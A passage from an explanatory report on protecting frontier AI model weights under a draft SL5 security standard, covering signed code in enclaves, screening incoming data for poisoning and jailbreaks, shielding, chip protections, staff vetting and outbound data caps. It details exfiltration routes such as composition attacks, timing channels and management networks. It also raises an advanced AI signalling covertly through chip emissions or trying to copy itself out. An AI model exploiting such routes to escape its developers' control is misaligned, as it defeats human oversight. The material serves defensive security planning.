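4. Before the code can touch the flagship, Calder tests it to a standard suited to state attackers. Reviewers look for bugs, and also for anything that might hide pieces of the weights in an output file.
5. Calder signs the approved version. A digital signature is a number computed from the code and a secret key, and changing even one character of the code makes it invalid. Two people authorize the run on the flagship, at least one of them a cleared custodian of the weights.
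6. The code enters the enclave, where the AI chips check the signature themselves and refuse to run anything without a valid one. A chip also has to prove that it is genuine and runs approved firmware (its built-in control software) before it receives sensitive data.
7. The program trains the model and condenses the results inside the enclave. A record of the loss at 10,000 training steps takes up about 40 kilobytes, or one fifty-millionth of the size of the weights.
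8. The record crosses a hardware limit on outgoing data, while monitoring software looks for hidden messages and unusual traffic. It then arrives at the researcher's workstation.

Fixing a failed run is the slow part. If the run crashes, the most useful evidence is often a memory dump, a copy of everything the program was working on, which might include weights. The dump has to stay inside the enclave, so the researcher sees only an error message, guesses at the cause, fixes the code and starts again at the third step. If testing and signing take a day, the researcher gets about five attempts a week on the flagship. The delay matters less if most problems show up on small models first.

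Signed code can still leak data if an attacker controls the host computer, which determines what the chip runs. One approved operation might move a block of weights in memory, and another might write whatever is in that block to an output. Each is harmless in normal use, but together they export the weights. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack. They suggest that the chip's firmware could accept operations only in an approved order, or that engineers could fuse a whole job into one program and check it as a unit. They say it is an open question whether either method would work for training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability.

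### Screening what comes in

An isolated research network still needs data from outside, such as web pages for training, test questions and software libraries. An attacker who cannot reach the network can try to put something harmful in that data. In the SL5 draft, all external data therefore goes first to a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems.

The draft requires screening of anything an AI model might read, including text, images, audio, video, code and configuration files. Software looks for three kinds of attack. Poisoned training data teaches a model a hidden behavior, such as writing insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules. Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly so that a model misreads them. Data that passes can enter the enclave, and the company quarantines whatever the software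 flags or cannot process. Human reviewers check all or a sample of the quarantined data.

Thiergart and colleagues describe reliable detection as an open research problem and call the best available defenses "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries". Detection is difficult partly because malicious content can look harmless. A virus scanner can search for known harmful code, but a poisoned document may consist of normal sentences whose effect appears only after a model has trained on thousands of similar ones. A state can also build its own copies of likely detectors and revise its attack until it passes them. Some attacks target the screening itself, such as code containing instructions meant to fool an AI reviewer.

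The volume of data makes this harder. Suppose Calder brings in ten million documents, and an attacker wrote 100 of them. A detector that catches 90 percent of malicious documents lets ten through. If it also wrongly flags one harmless document in a thousand, reviewers face about 10,000 false alarms. A stricter setting would catch more of the attacker's documents but overwhelm reviewers with false alarms. The draft suggests stricter settings for riskier material, such as training data and the code that runs the company's infrastructure. Reviewers would still see only flagged documents, so nobody would check the malicious ones that passed.

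The company also has to record which version of the detector screened each file, so it can rescan old data when detection improves. A rescan may reveal that a model has already trained on poisoned data, and the company then has to decide whether to retrain it. Staging can't solve this problem, but it ensures that all data passes through one point where the company can add better detectors later.

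Malicious data that gets past the screen is inside both air gaps. The outbound limit would still make the weights hard to steal, because the attacker has to get them out. But it would not stop sabotage, since a model that quietly gives wrong research advice does its damage without sending anything to the attacker.

### Few people, many machines

Calder's enclave might admit ten people who can read the weights, but for a frontier model it may fill a data center. A large training run uses tens of thousands of AI chips, which constantly exchange partial results and act as one machine. Each chip holds part of the model, and the storage system holds the checkpoints. An eavesdropper could also reconstruct weights from the data that passes over the network connecting the chips. The chips, network and storage therefore all belong inside the enclave.

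A cluster this size also needs constant repair. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in the largest AI data centers fails every day, and sometimes every hour. Technicians have to replace the broken parts, so more people enter the enclave than can read the weights. Failed chips and storage drives may still hold data, so the company has to wipe or destroy them before they leave the enclave.

The outer tier also needs chips, since the prototypes and AI-written experiments run there. A company therefore has to predict how much hardware each tier will need and divide it between them. It can't easily shift capacity from one day to the next, because it has to check racks for tampering before they enter the enclave and clear them of secrets before they leave. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether an enclave needs its own building or whether a separate room or rack is enough. Separate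 racks would make it easier to divide a data center between the tiers, but would put people and equipment from the outer tier much closer to the weights.

A smaller first step is to isolate only inference. Nevo proposes government-backed pilot facilities that run finished models but do not train them from scratch. These would need far fewer chips than a full training site and could also house models found to be dangerous only after training. A pilot would show whether the access rules and repair procedures work.

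### One building per enclave

The SL5 draft confines each Weight Enclave to one facility and bans direct network links between enclaves. A company that needs to move more data between enclaves than the outbound limit allows therefore has to encrypt the data and carry it on physical drives.

The rule follows from the limit on outgoing data, which only works while the enclave's outputs are small. Training across two sites makes them huge. At each training step, the chips compute gradients, which are used to adjust the weights, and must combine them before the next step. A full gradient contains one number per weight, so it is about as large as the model, and a link fast enough to exchange gradients is also fast enough to steal the weights.

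If a link is so slow that stealing the weights would take six months, sending a single gradient over it would also take six months, and an ordinary training run may exchange gradients thousands of times a day. Compressing the gradients or exchanging them less often reduces the traffic, but a link fast enough for training would still be a serious risk.

The single-facility rule conflicts with how the industry is building. Companies have started to train across several sites because each site can use only as much power and cooling as its location provides. Microsoft, for example, connects data centers at different locations with dedicated fiber-optic cables. Guo and Tomlinson warn that such connections expose internal networks to public infrastructure, where attackers can intercept or alter the traffic. Under the rule, a company whose model needs more power than one site can supply has to find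 a larger site, train a smaller model or change its training method.

Thiergart and colleagues offer a speculative alternative in which several sites do reinforcement learning and exchange gradients once a day on physical drives. Reinforcement learning might suit this because the model spends much of the time attempting tasks, and each site can do that with its own copy of the weights. But a 90-day run would have only 90 exchanges, and the copies would diverge between exchanges. Nobody has shown that this would produce a model as good as one trained in the usual way.

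The drives would also be a security risk. A courier would regularly carry terabytes of data past guards who are there to stop data from leaving, so the encryption keys must never travel with the drives. The rule is easier to follow once training is over. Redwood Research suggests training in one data center and then physically moving the weights to another for inference, which would take one shipment per model version.

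The rest of the SL5 Network can span several sites over encrypted links. Each link passes through at least two successive encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one maker's product does not expose the traffic. If all the devices failed, a spy could read research data but would not get a fast route to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether even several such devices could protect a long-distance link between enclaves from a state, and they have asked for evidence. If evidence shows that they could, the ban on links between enclaves could be relaxed, which would make training across sites much more practical.

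### How a boundary erodes

A correctly built boundary can still fail over the following year as people make exceptions to rules that slow their work. Suppose that signing code usually takes a day, and a customer demonstration is tomorrow. A manager approves a shortcut for one program. It works, so the next team asks for it too, and after a few months the reviewers sign most programs after a quick look. Exceptions that expire automatically help prevent this, as does having enough reviewers to keep the queue short.

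The ban on interactive coding makes it harder for engineers to debug inside the enclave, so stray copies, like the one on Calder's test server, become more tempting. Thiergart said in May 2025 that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, although she expected this to become less common. A company can reduce the demand for such copies by giving engineers a substitute, such as a model with the flagship's architecture but random weights. This model would crash in many of the same ways, and a thief would learn only the architecture from it.

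Management networks can bypass the boundary without anyone breaking a rule. Most servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart the machine, update its firmware and read its temperature remotely. It works even when the main operating system is off, and it usually has its own network cable. Guo and Tomlinson list known weaknesses that have let attackers steal passwords, take full remote control or move from the controller into the server, and they describe these controllers as connecting to a central management zone. If Calder ran all its data centers from one such zone on the ordinary company network, a hacker in that zone could reach machines inside the enclave without touching the guarded link.

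The enclave needs its own management zone, inside the boundary and with its own administrators. Some information still has to come out, because the security team wants logs and the building's engineers want to know whether the cooling works. If a company doesn't count these small streams toward its limit on outgoing data, an intruder can use them to get around the limit, and over several months even a slow stream can carry out keys or training methods.

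Many of the attack routes in Nevo's essay go around a defense instead of through it, for example by exploiting incorrect settings or alternative ways to log in, such as an emergency account that skips the usual checks. These weaknesses are hard to find by inspecting the boundary because they occur where people don't expect them. The SL5 draft builds on a NIST control that requires exfiltration tests, in which a company's own testers try to get data out, but it leaves the frequency to the company. Calder could plant a dummy file the size of the flagship in the enclave and ask a team to get it out by any route they can find, including the management network, the courier drives and the bin of broken parts.

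## Building and staffing the enclave

Calder's testers could also try to get the dummy file out by bribing a guard, tapping a cable in the ceiling, or pointing an antenna at the wall from a van outside. The SL5 draft covers these routes by borrowing the US government's rules for SCIFs. ODNI's 2010 directive, ICD 705, sets out the basic rules, and a set of standards called ICS 705 fills in the details.

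Thiergart and colleagues adapt the rules for private companies by replacing classified information with covered models and company secrets, and government clearances with the draft's own top vetting level. They apply only some of the rules, and they think SL5 may eventually need an updated version with additions for AI data centers. The government has adjusted its rules to the market before. In April 2012 the *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec*, the construction manual for SCIFs, dropped an encryption standard because commercial alarm systems could not meet it.

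### Walls, doors and alarms

Protection starts well outside the enclave, with fences, guarded lobbies and controlled areas that give guards more chances to notice an intruder. The Red Zone begins at a continuous shell of walls, floor and ceiling. The walls have to continue to the structure above, because a burglar can lift a ceiling tile and climb over a wall that stops at the suspended ceiling, as ordinary office walls often do. The builder also has to close the gap around every air duct, power line and fire-suppression pipe that passes through the shell.

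The shell also has to block sound. The draft calls for Sound Group 3 or 4 under the US standards. At Group 3, someone outside may faintly hear loud speech but can't understand it. At Group 4, even very loud sounds are faint or inaudible. Red Zones have no windows unless a safety code requires them. Any required windows must not open and must block light and radio signals.

Everyone enters and leaves through a mantrap with sensors that detect a second person slipping through. Motion detectors cover the space inside. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if the company stores its secrets in the open, or within 15 if staff lock everything in government-approved containers when they leave. Staff can't lock a hall of running servers in containers, so an enclave presumably has to meet the five-minute limit.

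That limit affects where a company can build. Cheap land and power are often far from a police station, so a remote site would need its own guards. Keeping one guard on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time employees, and a response team of two takes more than eight.

The SL5 draft requires all enclave traffic that leaves the Red Zone, even if encrypted, to run through a protected distribution system, which means hardened conduit or cable carriers fitted with alarms. Ordinary SCIF rules require this only for unencrypted traffic. The extra protection makes sense against a state, which could record the encrypted data and wait until it finds a flaw in the encryption device or obtains a key.

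### Shielding against stray signals

Electronic equipment can leak information through the faint radio signals that wires give off when their current changes, and through its power use, which rises and falls with the work its chips are doing. TEMPEST is the US government's name for the study of such leaks and the measures against them. The SL5 draft requires radio shielding around each Red Zone and equipment that smooths its power supply, so that a spy monitoring the power line outside can't see the pattern. All equipment must use wired connections, and staff must remove or disable any wireless parts. As far as possible, builders should include these measures in the original construction.

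Systems in the enclave that process covered models need a second layer, a shielded enclosure around each rack. The draft specifies 100 decibels of attenuation, which reduces a signal's power to one ten-billionth, at frequencies from one kilohertz to ten gigahertz. That range includes Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and most phone signals.

Shielding the racks matters because the outer shield does not protect against a receiver hidden inside the building. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that an advanced AI might vary a chip's emissions to communicate secretly, for example by alternating between heavy and light computation in a pattern like Morse code.

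Shielding a rack of AI chips is difficult because the rack needs far more cooling than a typical office server, and every opening for air or coolant could leak radio signals. Shielded rooms often use metal honeycomb vents, whose cells let air through but are too narrow for radio waves. At ten gigahertz the waves are three centimeters long, so the cells have to be narrower than about 1.5 centimeters and several times deeper than they are wide, which restricts airflow. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether the racks need the full 100 decibels of shielding or could meet a weaker specification.

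A company that follows ordinary data center standards would probably not build any of this. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, finds that outside classified settings, widely used standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on stray signals for data centers that train frontier models.

### What the chips have to do

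Walls and shielding don't stop a disloyal technician who works inside, or malware on the host, the server that controls a group of AI chips. The SL5 draft therefore requires the chips to protect the weights even if an attacker controls the host, taps the cables between chips or physically attacks the hardware.

Each chip needs an identity that nobody can forge. The manufacturer can burn a unique secret key into the chip, and the chip uses that key to sign a record of the firmware it started with. Chips also have to check each other's identity before they exchange data, without relying on the host to confirm it.

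The chip must also control access to its own memory, because a host computer can normally read an AI chip's memory directly. When encrypted weights arrive, the chip closes part of its memory to the host before decrypting them. After the computation, it encrypts any data that has to leave before reopening the memory. If it did either in the wrong order, malware on the host could copy the weights while they were briefly exposed. Data also has to stay encrypted on the links between chips, including the fast ones inside a server.

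The weights must be unencrypted while the chip computes with them, which makes the processor cores and memory worth attacking physically. The draft requires the chip to detect tampering and suggests that the chip could erase its data in response.

Current chips don't meet all of these requirements. Their makers' guarantees exclude physical attacks, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host's main processor for both code checking and memory isolation. No current product prevents composition attacks either. Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that removes the host's processor from the parts that users have to trust, but a company can't order a data center full of such chips.

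The NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson also covers threats from the rest of the machine. Malicious firmware runs beneath the operating system and can survive reinstalling the system or replacing the disk. Network cards, storage controllers and motherboards all have firmware, but the SL5 draft's detailed firmware rules apply only to the AI chips and leave other components to existing government frameworks. Guo and Tomlinson also warn that a chip may keep traces of one job in memory and expose them to the next user. Researchers have used a Rowhammer attack, which flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighboring cells, to make models on graphics chips less accurate. Physical isolation keeps outsiders away from these weaknesses but does not remove them.

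The SL5 draft requires companies to test a sample of chips before accepting a delivery, to confirm that the security features work. Sampling is good at finding a design flaw that affects every chip, but much worse at finding a few sabotaged ones. If a spy has altered 100 chips in a delivery of 10,000, testing 300 at random gives about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one. If the spy has altered only ten, the chance falls to about 26 percent. Even if the sample includes an altered chip, the test may not detect the sabotage. The draft also calls for physical inspection of critical hardware, with methods such as X-rays.

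### Vetting and watching staff

The SL5 draft assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on its access to covered models and security systems. Everyone fills in a private version of the SF-86, the questionnaire the US government uses for security clearances. The requirements then increase with each level.

| Level | Checks and monitoring | Obligations |
| --- | --- | --- |
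| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Periodic criminal checks and account audits | Confidentiality agreement; acknowledgment of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | More monitoring than at SenL-2 | Also report foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also interviews with the employee and their references | Also notify the company of travel; accept that sensitive actions need two people |
| SenL-5, for custodians of the weights | The same interviews; intensive monitoring of work on the protected systems | Also special custodian rules; restrictions after leaving the company |

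The company repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. It also rescreens people who move to a more sensitive job or whose behavior triggers a warning. An insider-threat team combines information from the security, legal and personnel departments and can suspend someone's access.

Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited". A company may use only records it can lawfully obtain, so it can't search intelligence files to check whether an applicant's business partner works for a foreign spy agency. Privacy law may also restrict monitoring. Their draft lists Illinois and California, where many leading AI companies are based, as places where the planned monitoring might not be feasible. It also leaves open how to screen employees who are not US citizens.

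RAND's benchmark for protecting the most sensitive insights, ISL5, is stricter. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues limit access to people cleared within a single country's system, with no routine access for foreign nationals. AI companies recruit worldwide, so this rule would exclude some of their best researchers.

The two-person rule partly makes up for weak vetting. The draft requires two authorized people to be present in a Red Zone at all times and two people to approve sensitive operations on the weights. The company can enforce the approval rule cryptographically by splitting a key between two people. One gets a random number and the other gets the key combined with that number. Neither half reveals anything about the key, but together they reproduce it.

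A spy service can defeat the two-person rule by recruiting two people, so companies should rotate the pairs. Calder's ten custodians can form 45 different pairs. If Calder picks a pair at random for each shift, two recruited custodians would work together on average once in 45 shifts, or about every nine weeks with five shifts a week. Rotation doesn't prevent an attack, but it slows one down and gives the insider-threat team more time to notice.

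### Who may work in a Red Zone alone?

The vetting rules conflict with the layout of the SL5 Network, because every research workstation has to be in a Red Zone, which only SenL-5 staff may enter without an escort. Under the draft, even people at SenL-4 need continuous escort by someone at SenL-5, and the company must log everything the escorted person does.

Calder has ten people who need to read the flagship's weights and, say, 300 researchers who need desks on the research network. If it vetted all the researchers to SenL-5, the top level would grow from 10 people to about 310. If it used escorts instead and each one could watch ten researchers, it would need 30 escorts at a time, all vetted to SenL-5. An escort watching ten screens would probably not notice a researcher copying something subtle.

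Vetting everyone to the top level has drawbacks beyond the extra interviews. SenL-5 comes with intensive monitoring and restrictions on later jobs, which would put off applicants who never intend to touch the weights. It could also weaken the checks, since a team that has to investigate 310 people can spend less time on each. Spies would also have more people with the highest level of trust to approach.

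There is a reasonable case for the strict rule of treating every researcher as a custodian of the weights. The research network holds model answers and unpublished methods, and someone left alone in the room for a few minutes could attach a device to a workstation. Researchers also talk to each other, so a spy among them could learn a lot without special access. But two-person presence, mantraps and locked equipment would reduce these risks without such a rule.

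The simplest fix would be two kinds of Red Zone. Research offices could admit people at SenL-3 or SenL-4, while the rooms that contain the weights would still require SenL-5. The task force may be moving in this direction. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, a page from what appears to be a working web copy of the standard, calls for vetting in proportion to a person's unescorted access to Weight Enclaves and does not mention the research network. Thiergart and colleagues date that copy's latest update to June 4, 2026. The escort rule is in a different part of the standard, though, so it is still unclear from the new wording who may work alone in a research office.

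### The dispute over physical measures

The experts RAND consulted disagreed about whether much of this construction is worth the money. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues gathered opinions from 20 participants through worksheets and a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and interviewed eight experts individually. Some with traditional cybersecurity backgrounds doubted that soundproofing, protection against stray signals and shielded compartmented facilities were necessary or cost-effective. Most from the intelligence community considered these measures essential for defending against states.

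The skeptics can point out that stealing a password or bribing an employee is usually easier and cheaper than parking a van full of receivers outside a data center. The RAND team's experts named human sources as their top concern, and money spent on copper shielding can't go to vetting or code review. Stray signals also carry little data. At one bit per second, a spy would need about 500,000 years to receive Calder's two-terabyte flagship model.

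The intelligence officials argue that a state with a thousand specialists can turn to harder attacks once a company has closed the easier routes. If the network is isolated and the staff are loyal, it will attack the enclosure itself. If it has already stolen an encrypted copy of the weights, it needs only the key, and at the same one bit per second, a 256-bit key takes a little over four minutes to extract. A microphone that picks up one conversation may also be enough to reveal a research method.

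Former intelligence officials may also know of attacks that governments have never made public. That would be a good reason to trust their judgment, but outsiders can't check whether they do. They may just as easily favor these measures because they have always worked in buildings that had them. The government has questioned its own security spending. In 1993 the director of central intelligence asked for a review to make security "simplified, more uniform, and more cost effective", which led to the Joint Security Commission's *Redefining Security*.

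The RAND sample can't settle the question. Of the 20 participants, one had expertise in radio attacks, three in hardware security and three in human intelligence, and some had more than one specialty. The report says "some" experts doubted the measures and "most" in the other group supported them, but gives no numbers.

A company can adopt some of these measures without the others, because the arguments apply to different parts of the building. Shielding is easiest to justify around the systems that handle keys, because keys are small and extremely valuable. Soundproofing matters in rooms where people discuss methods, but probably does little in a machine hall where fans drown out conversation. Under the SL5 draft, which SCIF rules apply depends on what the company is protecting. Much of the shielding is also hard to add later, because the company would have to shut down a working data center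 and rebuild the walls.

### Cost and accreditation

Thiergart and colleagues don't give a construction cost per square foot, which would vary with the site and the amount of shielding. The cost of the rooms can be estimated separately from the cost of waiting for them. If Calder gives 300 researchers 100 square feet each in Red Zones, it needs 30,000 square feet, so every additional $500 per square foot adds $15 million.

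Suppose the data center holds $1.2 billion worth of chips that lose their value steadily over five years. Each month they sit idle costs $20 million, more than the additional $15 million for the offices. These figures are invented, but they suggest that delays in construction and approval could easily cost a frontier company more than the walls.

A government SCIF needs approval from people outside the project. The Society of American Military Engineers (SAME, 2024) says that an accrediting official from the responsible agency works with a certified TEMPEST technical authority, a government employee who reviews the designs and gives final direction on shielding. Final accreditation typically requires a series of approvals. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that specialized construction, accreditation and possible coordination with the government can together take years at ISL5.

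In the SL5 draft, the company's chief security officer or site security manager approves the building. This is faster than government accreditation and available to a company without a government sponsor. But the approver works for a company that wants the building open, and may lack the government's classified knowledge of how spies break into such places. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

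A company could reduce the conflict of interest by hiring independent inspectors with experience with government facilities and having them report to the board. It could also build to the full ICD 705 rules, even where the draft requires only some of them. That would cost more but make later government accreditation easier if the company wanted classified contracts or government help with vetting.

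Companies may have to compete with the government for builders. According to SIA (2026), a security industry trade association, the Director of National Intelligence ordered in January 2025 that all US SCIFs meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028. The same deadline covers facilities for special access programs, which handle other highly restricted secrets. The SL5 Task Force is aiming for about the same time, so demand for shielding contractors and TEMPEST specialists could peak just as AI companies need them.

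### What has to be ready before the six months begin

A company could plausibly disconnect the network, move the weights, replace the keys and start enforcing the escort rules within the six months the task force allows for activating SL5, but it could not design a chip or put up a shielded building in that time. The first draft of the standard therefore concentrates on the work that takes longest.

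| What the company needs | Why it takes years | What it could leave for the last six months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red Zones and shielded racks | Site selection, construction and shielding all come before approval | Final inspection, and moving staff and weights in |
| AI chips with the required protections | Manufacturers have to include them before they finalize the design | Switching the features on and testing a sample |
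| Trusted suppliers | The company has to check suppliers and extend its rules to their subcontractors | Repeat checks on new deliveries |
| Vetted staff | Investigations and interviews take time, and some people will fail or refuse | Updating checks and granting access |
| Government help with vetting | It may need a contract or a new law | Using an agreement that already exists |

The chips are the hardest item for one company to arrange, because it has to persuade a manufacturer years before delivery. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that only a few companies make the specialized hardware, which weakens buyers' bargaining power. Several AI companies would have a better chance of persuading a manufacturer if they asked for the same features. A joint request would also suit Nevo's proposal for a national effort, in which government and industry would work on hardware, software,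 staff and buildings at the same time.

The Foundation for American Innovation found that common security standards were not designed for AI training, leaving companies to treat training sites as ordinary data centers or improvise their own rules. It recommends starting from NIST's catalog of security controls and adding AI-specific requirements, as the SL5 draft does. The foundation also recommends treating the servers that store checkpoints and the networks that manage the hardware as among the most sensitive systems on the site.

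NIST's guidance, a July 2026 draft by Guo and Tomlinson, is at an earlier stage. It divides a data center's computing environment into four zones, for computing, storage, access and management, which a builder can use as a checklist of what has to fit inside the enclosure. The draft does not cover the building itself, so a company that starts construction now will have to rely mostly on SCIF rules and the SL5 draft, and risks having to change the building when federal guidance arrives.

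Trial sites could reveal expensive mistakes before then. According to MATS, a research training program, the SL5 team is prototyping mock data centers with frontier AI companies. A mock site could show whether shielded racks stay cool enough and whether technicians can repair them under the two-person rule.

The rule about who may enter a Red Zone unescorted also affects the six-month target. If Calder's investigators could complete five SenL-5 checks a week, they would need two weeks for the ten custodians and another 60 weeks for the 300 researchers. In six months they would finish fewer than half, so Calder would have to begin the checks about eight months before it decided to activate SL5, and repeat them every 13 months if it waited longer.

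## Limiting how much data can leave

An outbound cap limits how much data a spy can send out after getting past the enclave's vetting, walls and shielding. The company restricts the link out of the enclave so that it carries far less data than the weights contain, and engineers set the limit as if an attacker controlled every server inside the enclave.

The calculation is a single division:

time to steal the weights = size of the weights ÷ cap

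If outbound traffic is capped at 100 GB a day, copying out a 3 TB model takes 30 days. At 1 GB a day, it takes 3,000 days, or more than eight years, by which time the model would have little value. One gigabyte a day is an average of about 93 kilobits per second, less than twice the speed of a late-1990s telephone modem.

A cap on outbound data limits an attacker no matter how good their software is, which makes it attractive against a state that knows of flaws nobody else has found. It works only if the capped link is the only way out and nobody can raise the limit.

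### From a blog post to a draft standard

Ryan Greenblatt developed the idea in the 2024 Redwood Research post that proposed inner, intermediate and outer data centers. He argued that because weights are so large, a company might be able to run its normal business through a link too slow for an attacker to steal them.

The argument depends on how much text a model writes in its lifetime compared with its own size. Greenblatt reasoned that a company would not use its best model to process vastly more text than the model was trained on, because the company would do better to spend more on training a better one. Under a well-known rule for efficient training, a model is trained on about 20 tokens per weight, so its lifetime output might be within an order of magnitude or two of the number of weights. Also, most of the tokens a model processes are prompts, which never need to leave. Greenblatt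 accepted that the reasoning fails for cheaper models, which companies build for heavy use.

He imagined a future model with 100 TB of weights that wrote a short book for each of the eight billion people on Earth. With very good compression, the books would take up about 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the weights. Current models seem to be much smaller, since Anthropic referred to "multi-terabyte" weights in its February 2026 risk report. For a 3 TB model, the same books would take up more than three times as much space as the weights. That weakens the case for using a cap alone to protect a popular public product, but it matters much less for a model that only the company's staff use.

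Greenblatt estimated about a 25 percent chance that the scheme could cheaply guarantee that thieves would have to break into the building, and about a 60 percent chance that a serious effort to restrict uploads would at least be a useful line of defense. He wrote the post in about four hours, after 30 to 50 hours of thinking about the topic, and no security specialist had reviewed it.

A year later, in May 2025, Anthropic announced more than 100 new security controls, including a version of this idea. It singled out its "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit outbound data, as the control most particular to protecting weights. In the accompanying report, Anthropic called the control experimental and said that setting limits had forced it to find out how data left its systems, which also helped it detect intruders. It expected the limits, as they came down, to make it very difficult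 to get the weights out before anyone noticed. It also saw them as a step toward air-gapped networks, which it thought might eventually be necessary.

Anthropic designed these controls mainly to stop criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, and excluded states that target the company specifically. The February 2026 report also lists the limits as a safeguard against a model that tries to copy itself out, partly because employees watch for jobs that use an unusual amount of bandwidth.

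Outsiders can't judge how strict the limits are. According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the limits were still among ten controls Anthropic listed that summer, but the company had redacted its caveats on six of them without saying which six.

In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues call for a stricter version in which hardware enforces the cap, so that it works "even if attempts go undetected". Anthropic's limits slow a thief down so that staff have time to react, but staff may not notice a state that is good at staying hidden. Even after crossing the capped link, the weights would still be on an air-gapped research network, and the thief would need another way out.

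### Which uses allow a tight cap

The company can't set the cap on outgoing data below what its own work requires. Suppose 5,000 employees each read 100,000 tokens of the model's answers a day, about 75,000 words, which is more than most people would get through. At four bytes per token, that comes to 2 GB a day. Under that cap, copying out a 3 TB model would take 1,500 days.

A popular public service, by contrast, may send out about 1 TB of text a day, the volume used in the main example of *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025). At that rate, the same 3 TB model could leave in three days.

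The speed limit also has to be high enough for busy hours. If staff do all their reading in an eight-hour day, a link just fast enough to serve them could carry 6 GB in 24 hours, and a thief could use the 16 idle hours to copy data. Adding a daily quota would block that extra traffic.

AI agents make internal use harder to cap. If 10,000 agents each write 50 tokens a second around the clock, they produce about 173 GB a day. A cap high enough to allow all of that output would also allow the weights to be copied out in 17 days. Automated research of this kind is the SL5 draft's main use case.

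These figures assume that the thief sends the weights at full size. Researchers reported in January 2026 that a thief could shrink a model by a factor of 16 to 100 before sending it, with little loss of ability. The formula should therefore use the size of the smallest copy worth stealing.

| Cap | Full 3 TB model | Shrunk 16 times (188 GB) | Shrunk 100 times (30 GB) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 TB a day (public service) | 3 days | 4.5 hours | 43 minutes |
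| 100 GB a day | 30 days | 1.9 days | 7 hours |
| 2 GB a day (5,000 staff) | 1,500 days | 94 days | 15 days |
| 1 GB a day | 3,000 days | 188 days | 30 days |

At 2 GB a day, a model compressed to a sixteenth of its size takes 94 days to leave, about as long as Kimi's 93-day lag in December 2026. A model compressed to a hundredth of its size takes 15 days. To stretch that to 93 days, the company would need a cap of about 320 MB a day, or 16,000 tokens for each of the 5,000 employees. That is enough for ordinary questions, but not for anyone who reads long documents or code the model has written.

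A tight cap on outgoing data is practical for staff who read answers, evaluations that return scores, and interpretability work that condenses its results inside the enclave. Automated research can also fit under the cap if the agents send out much less than they write. For a public service, the cap alone would delay theft of the weights by minutes to days. This is not the guarantee Greenblatt hoped for, but it may still be useful if someone is ready to cut the link.

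### Every site with a copy adds a cap

If a company keeps a copy of the weights at each of ten sites and caps each site's outgoing data at 2 GB a day, up to 20 GB can leave the company each day. A thief who controlled all ten sites could take a different tenth of the weights from each and have the full 3 TB in 150 days instead of 1,500. Getting into ten sites is harder than getting into one, but probably not ten times harder if they all run the same software and share administrators.

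The company could divide a single allowance and give each site 200 MB a day, but each site needs spare capacity for its own busy hours and maintenance traffic, so the total tends to grow with the number of sites. But a backup site that answers no requests needs almost no outbound capacity, so its cap can be close to zero.

The limit has to apply to the cable that leaves the building, because the amounts allowed to individual servers add up. Rinberg and colleagues describe an attack in which 10,000 servers each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights. A seemingly strict limit of 1 GB a day per server would let those servers send 10 TB a day together, enough to leak a 3 TB model in about seven hours.

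### Building a meter that an intruder can't switch off

If a data limit is only a router setting, an attacker who takes over the router can remove it. Greenblatt suggests building the data center with a single entrance for all cables, and splitting the light in the outgoing fiber so that several meters each measure all the outgoing data. The meters could come from different manufacturing processes, so that one hidden flaw would not disable them all. They need no network connection, because a guard can read a display. Counting bits is simple enough that a company could build some of the meters from scratch.

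He also wants the outgoing cable to be slow. If the hardware is limited to two megabits per second, it can carry at most about 22 GB a day, so copying out a full 3 TB model would take 139 days even if every meter failed. Far more data enters the enclave than leaves it, so one-way cables could carry the incoming traffic without creating a fast route out.

The meters have to count every bit sent, including the headers that users never see. On an ordinary network, each message starts with a header of at least 320 bits, which gives its destination and other details. Greenblatt considers a message that carries ten tokens for each of 128 users and whose text compresses to about 130 bits. A standard header would make up most of that message, and a thief could hide data in it. He therefore assumes that the company would write its own network protocol with very short headers.

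Information can also leave in the timing of messages. If the enclave sends 1,000 messages a second and an outside observer can distinguish eight different delays, each message conveys three extra bits, or about 32 MB a day. That is under 2 percent of a 2 GB cap but a tenth of a 320 MB one. Sending messages at fixed intervals removes most of this channel but adds a slight delay and requires some padding when there is little to send.

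Exceptions can weaken the cap, as they can code signing. If raising the cap requires two authorized people to replace a component inside the Red Zone, the company at least has to do it deliberately.

### Sending less

The cap can be lower if the enclave sends out less data for the same amount of work. The easiest way to send less is to strip out the model's reasoning, the long working notes that current models often write before they answer. The SL5 draft suggests doing this before replies cross the boundary. If nine-tenths of the text is reasoning, outbound traffic falls by a factor of ten. Traffic also falls when a model writes several answers and software picks the best, because only the chosen one has to leave.

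The discarded text is still useful for security, so Greenblatt recommends storing all of it inside the enclave and having another AI read it for signs of trouble. Safety researchers outside who want to study how the model reasons would have to request samples, which would count against the cap.

The SL5 draft's arrangement for automated research, in which a covered model plans experiments and weaker models outside carry them out, also reduces outbound traffic. If each of the 10,000 agents sent one 2,000-token plan an hour instead of everything it writes, traffic would fall from 173 GB a day to 1.9 GB, about the same as for the 5,000 employees. The weaker models will make some mistakes that the stronger one would have avoided, so the company gives up some quality for security.

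Compression with a weaker model can reduce the traffic further. It works like this:

1. The company trains a small model to imitate the large one and puts a copy on each side of the boundary. It should choose a small model that it could afford to lose, since the copy outside has less protection.
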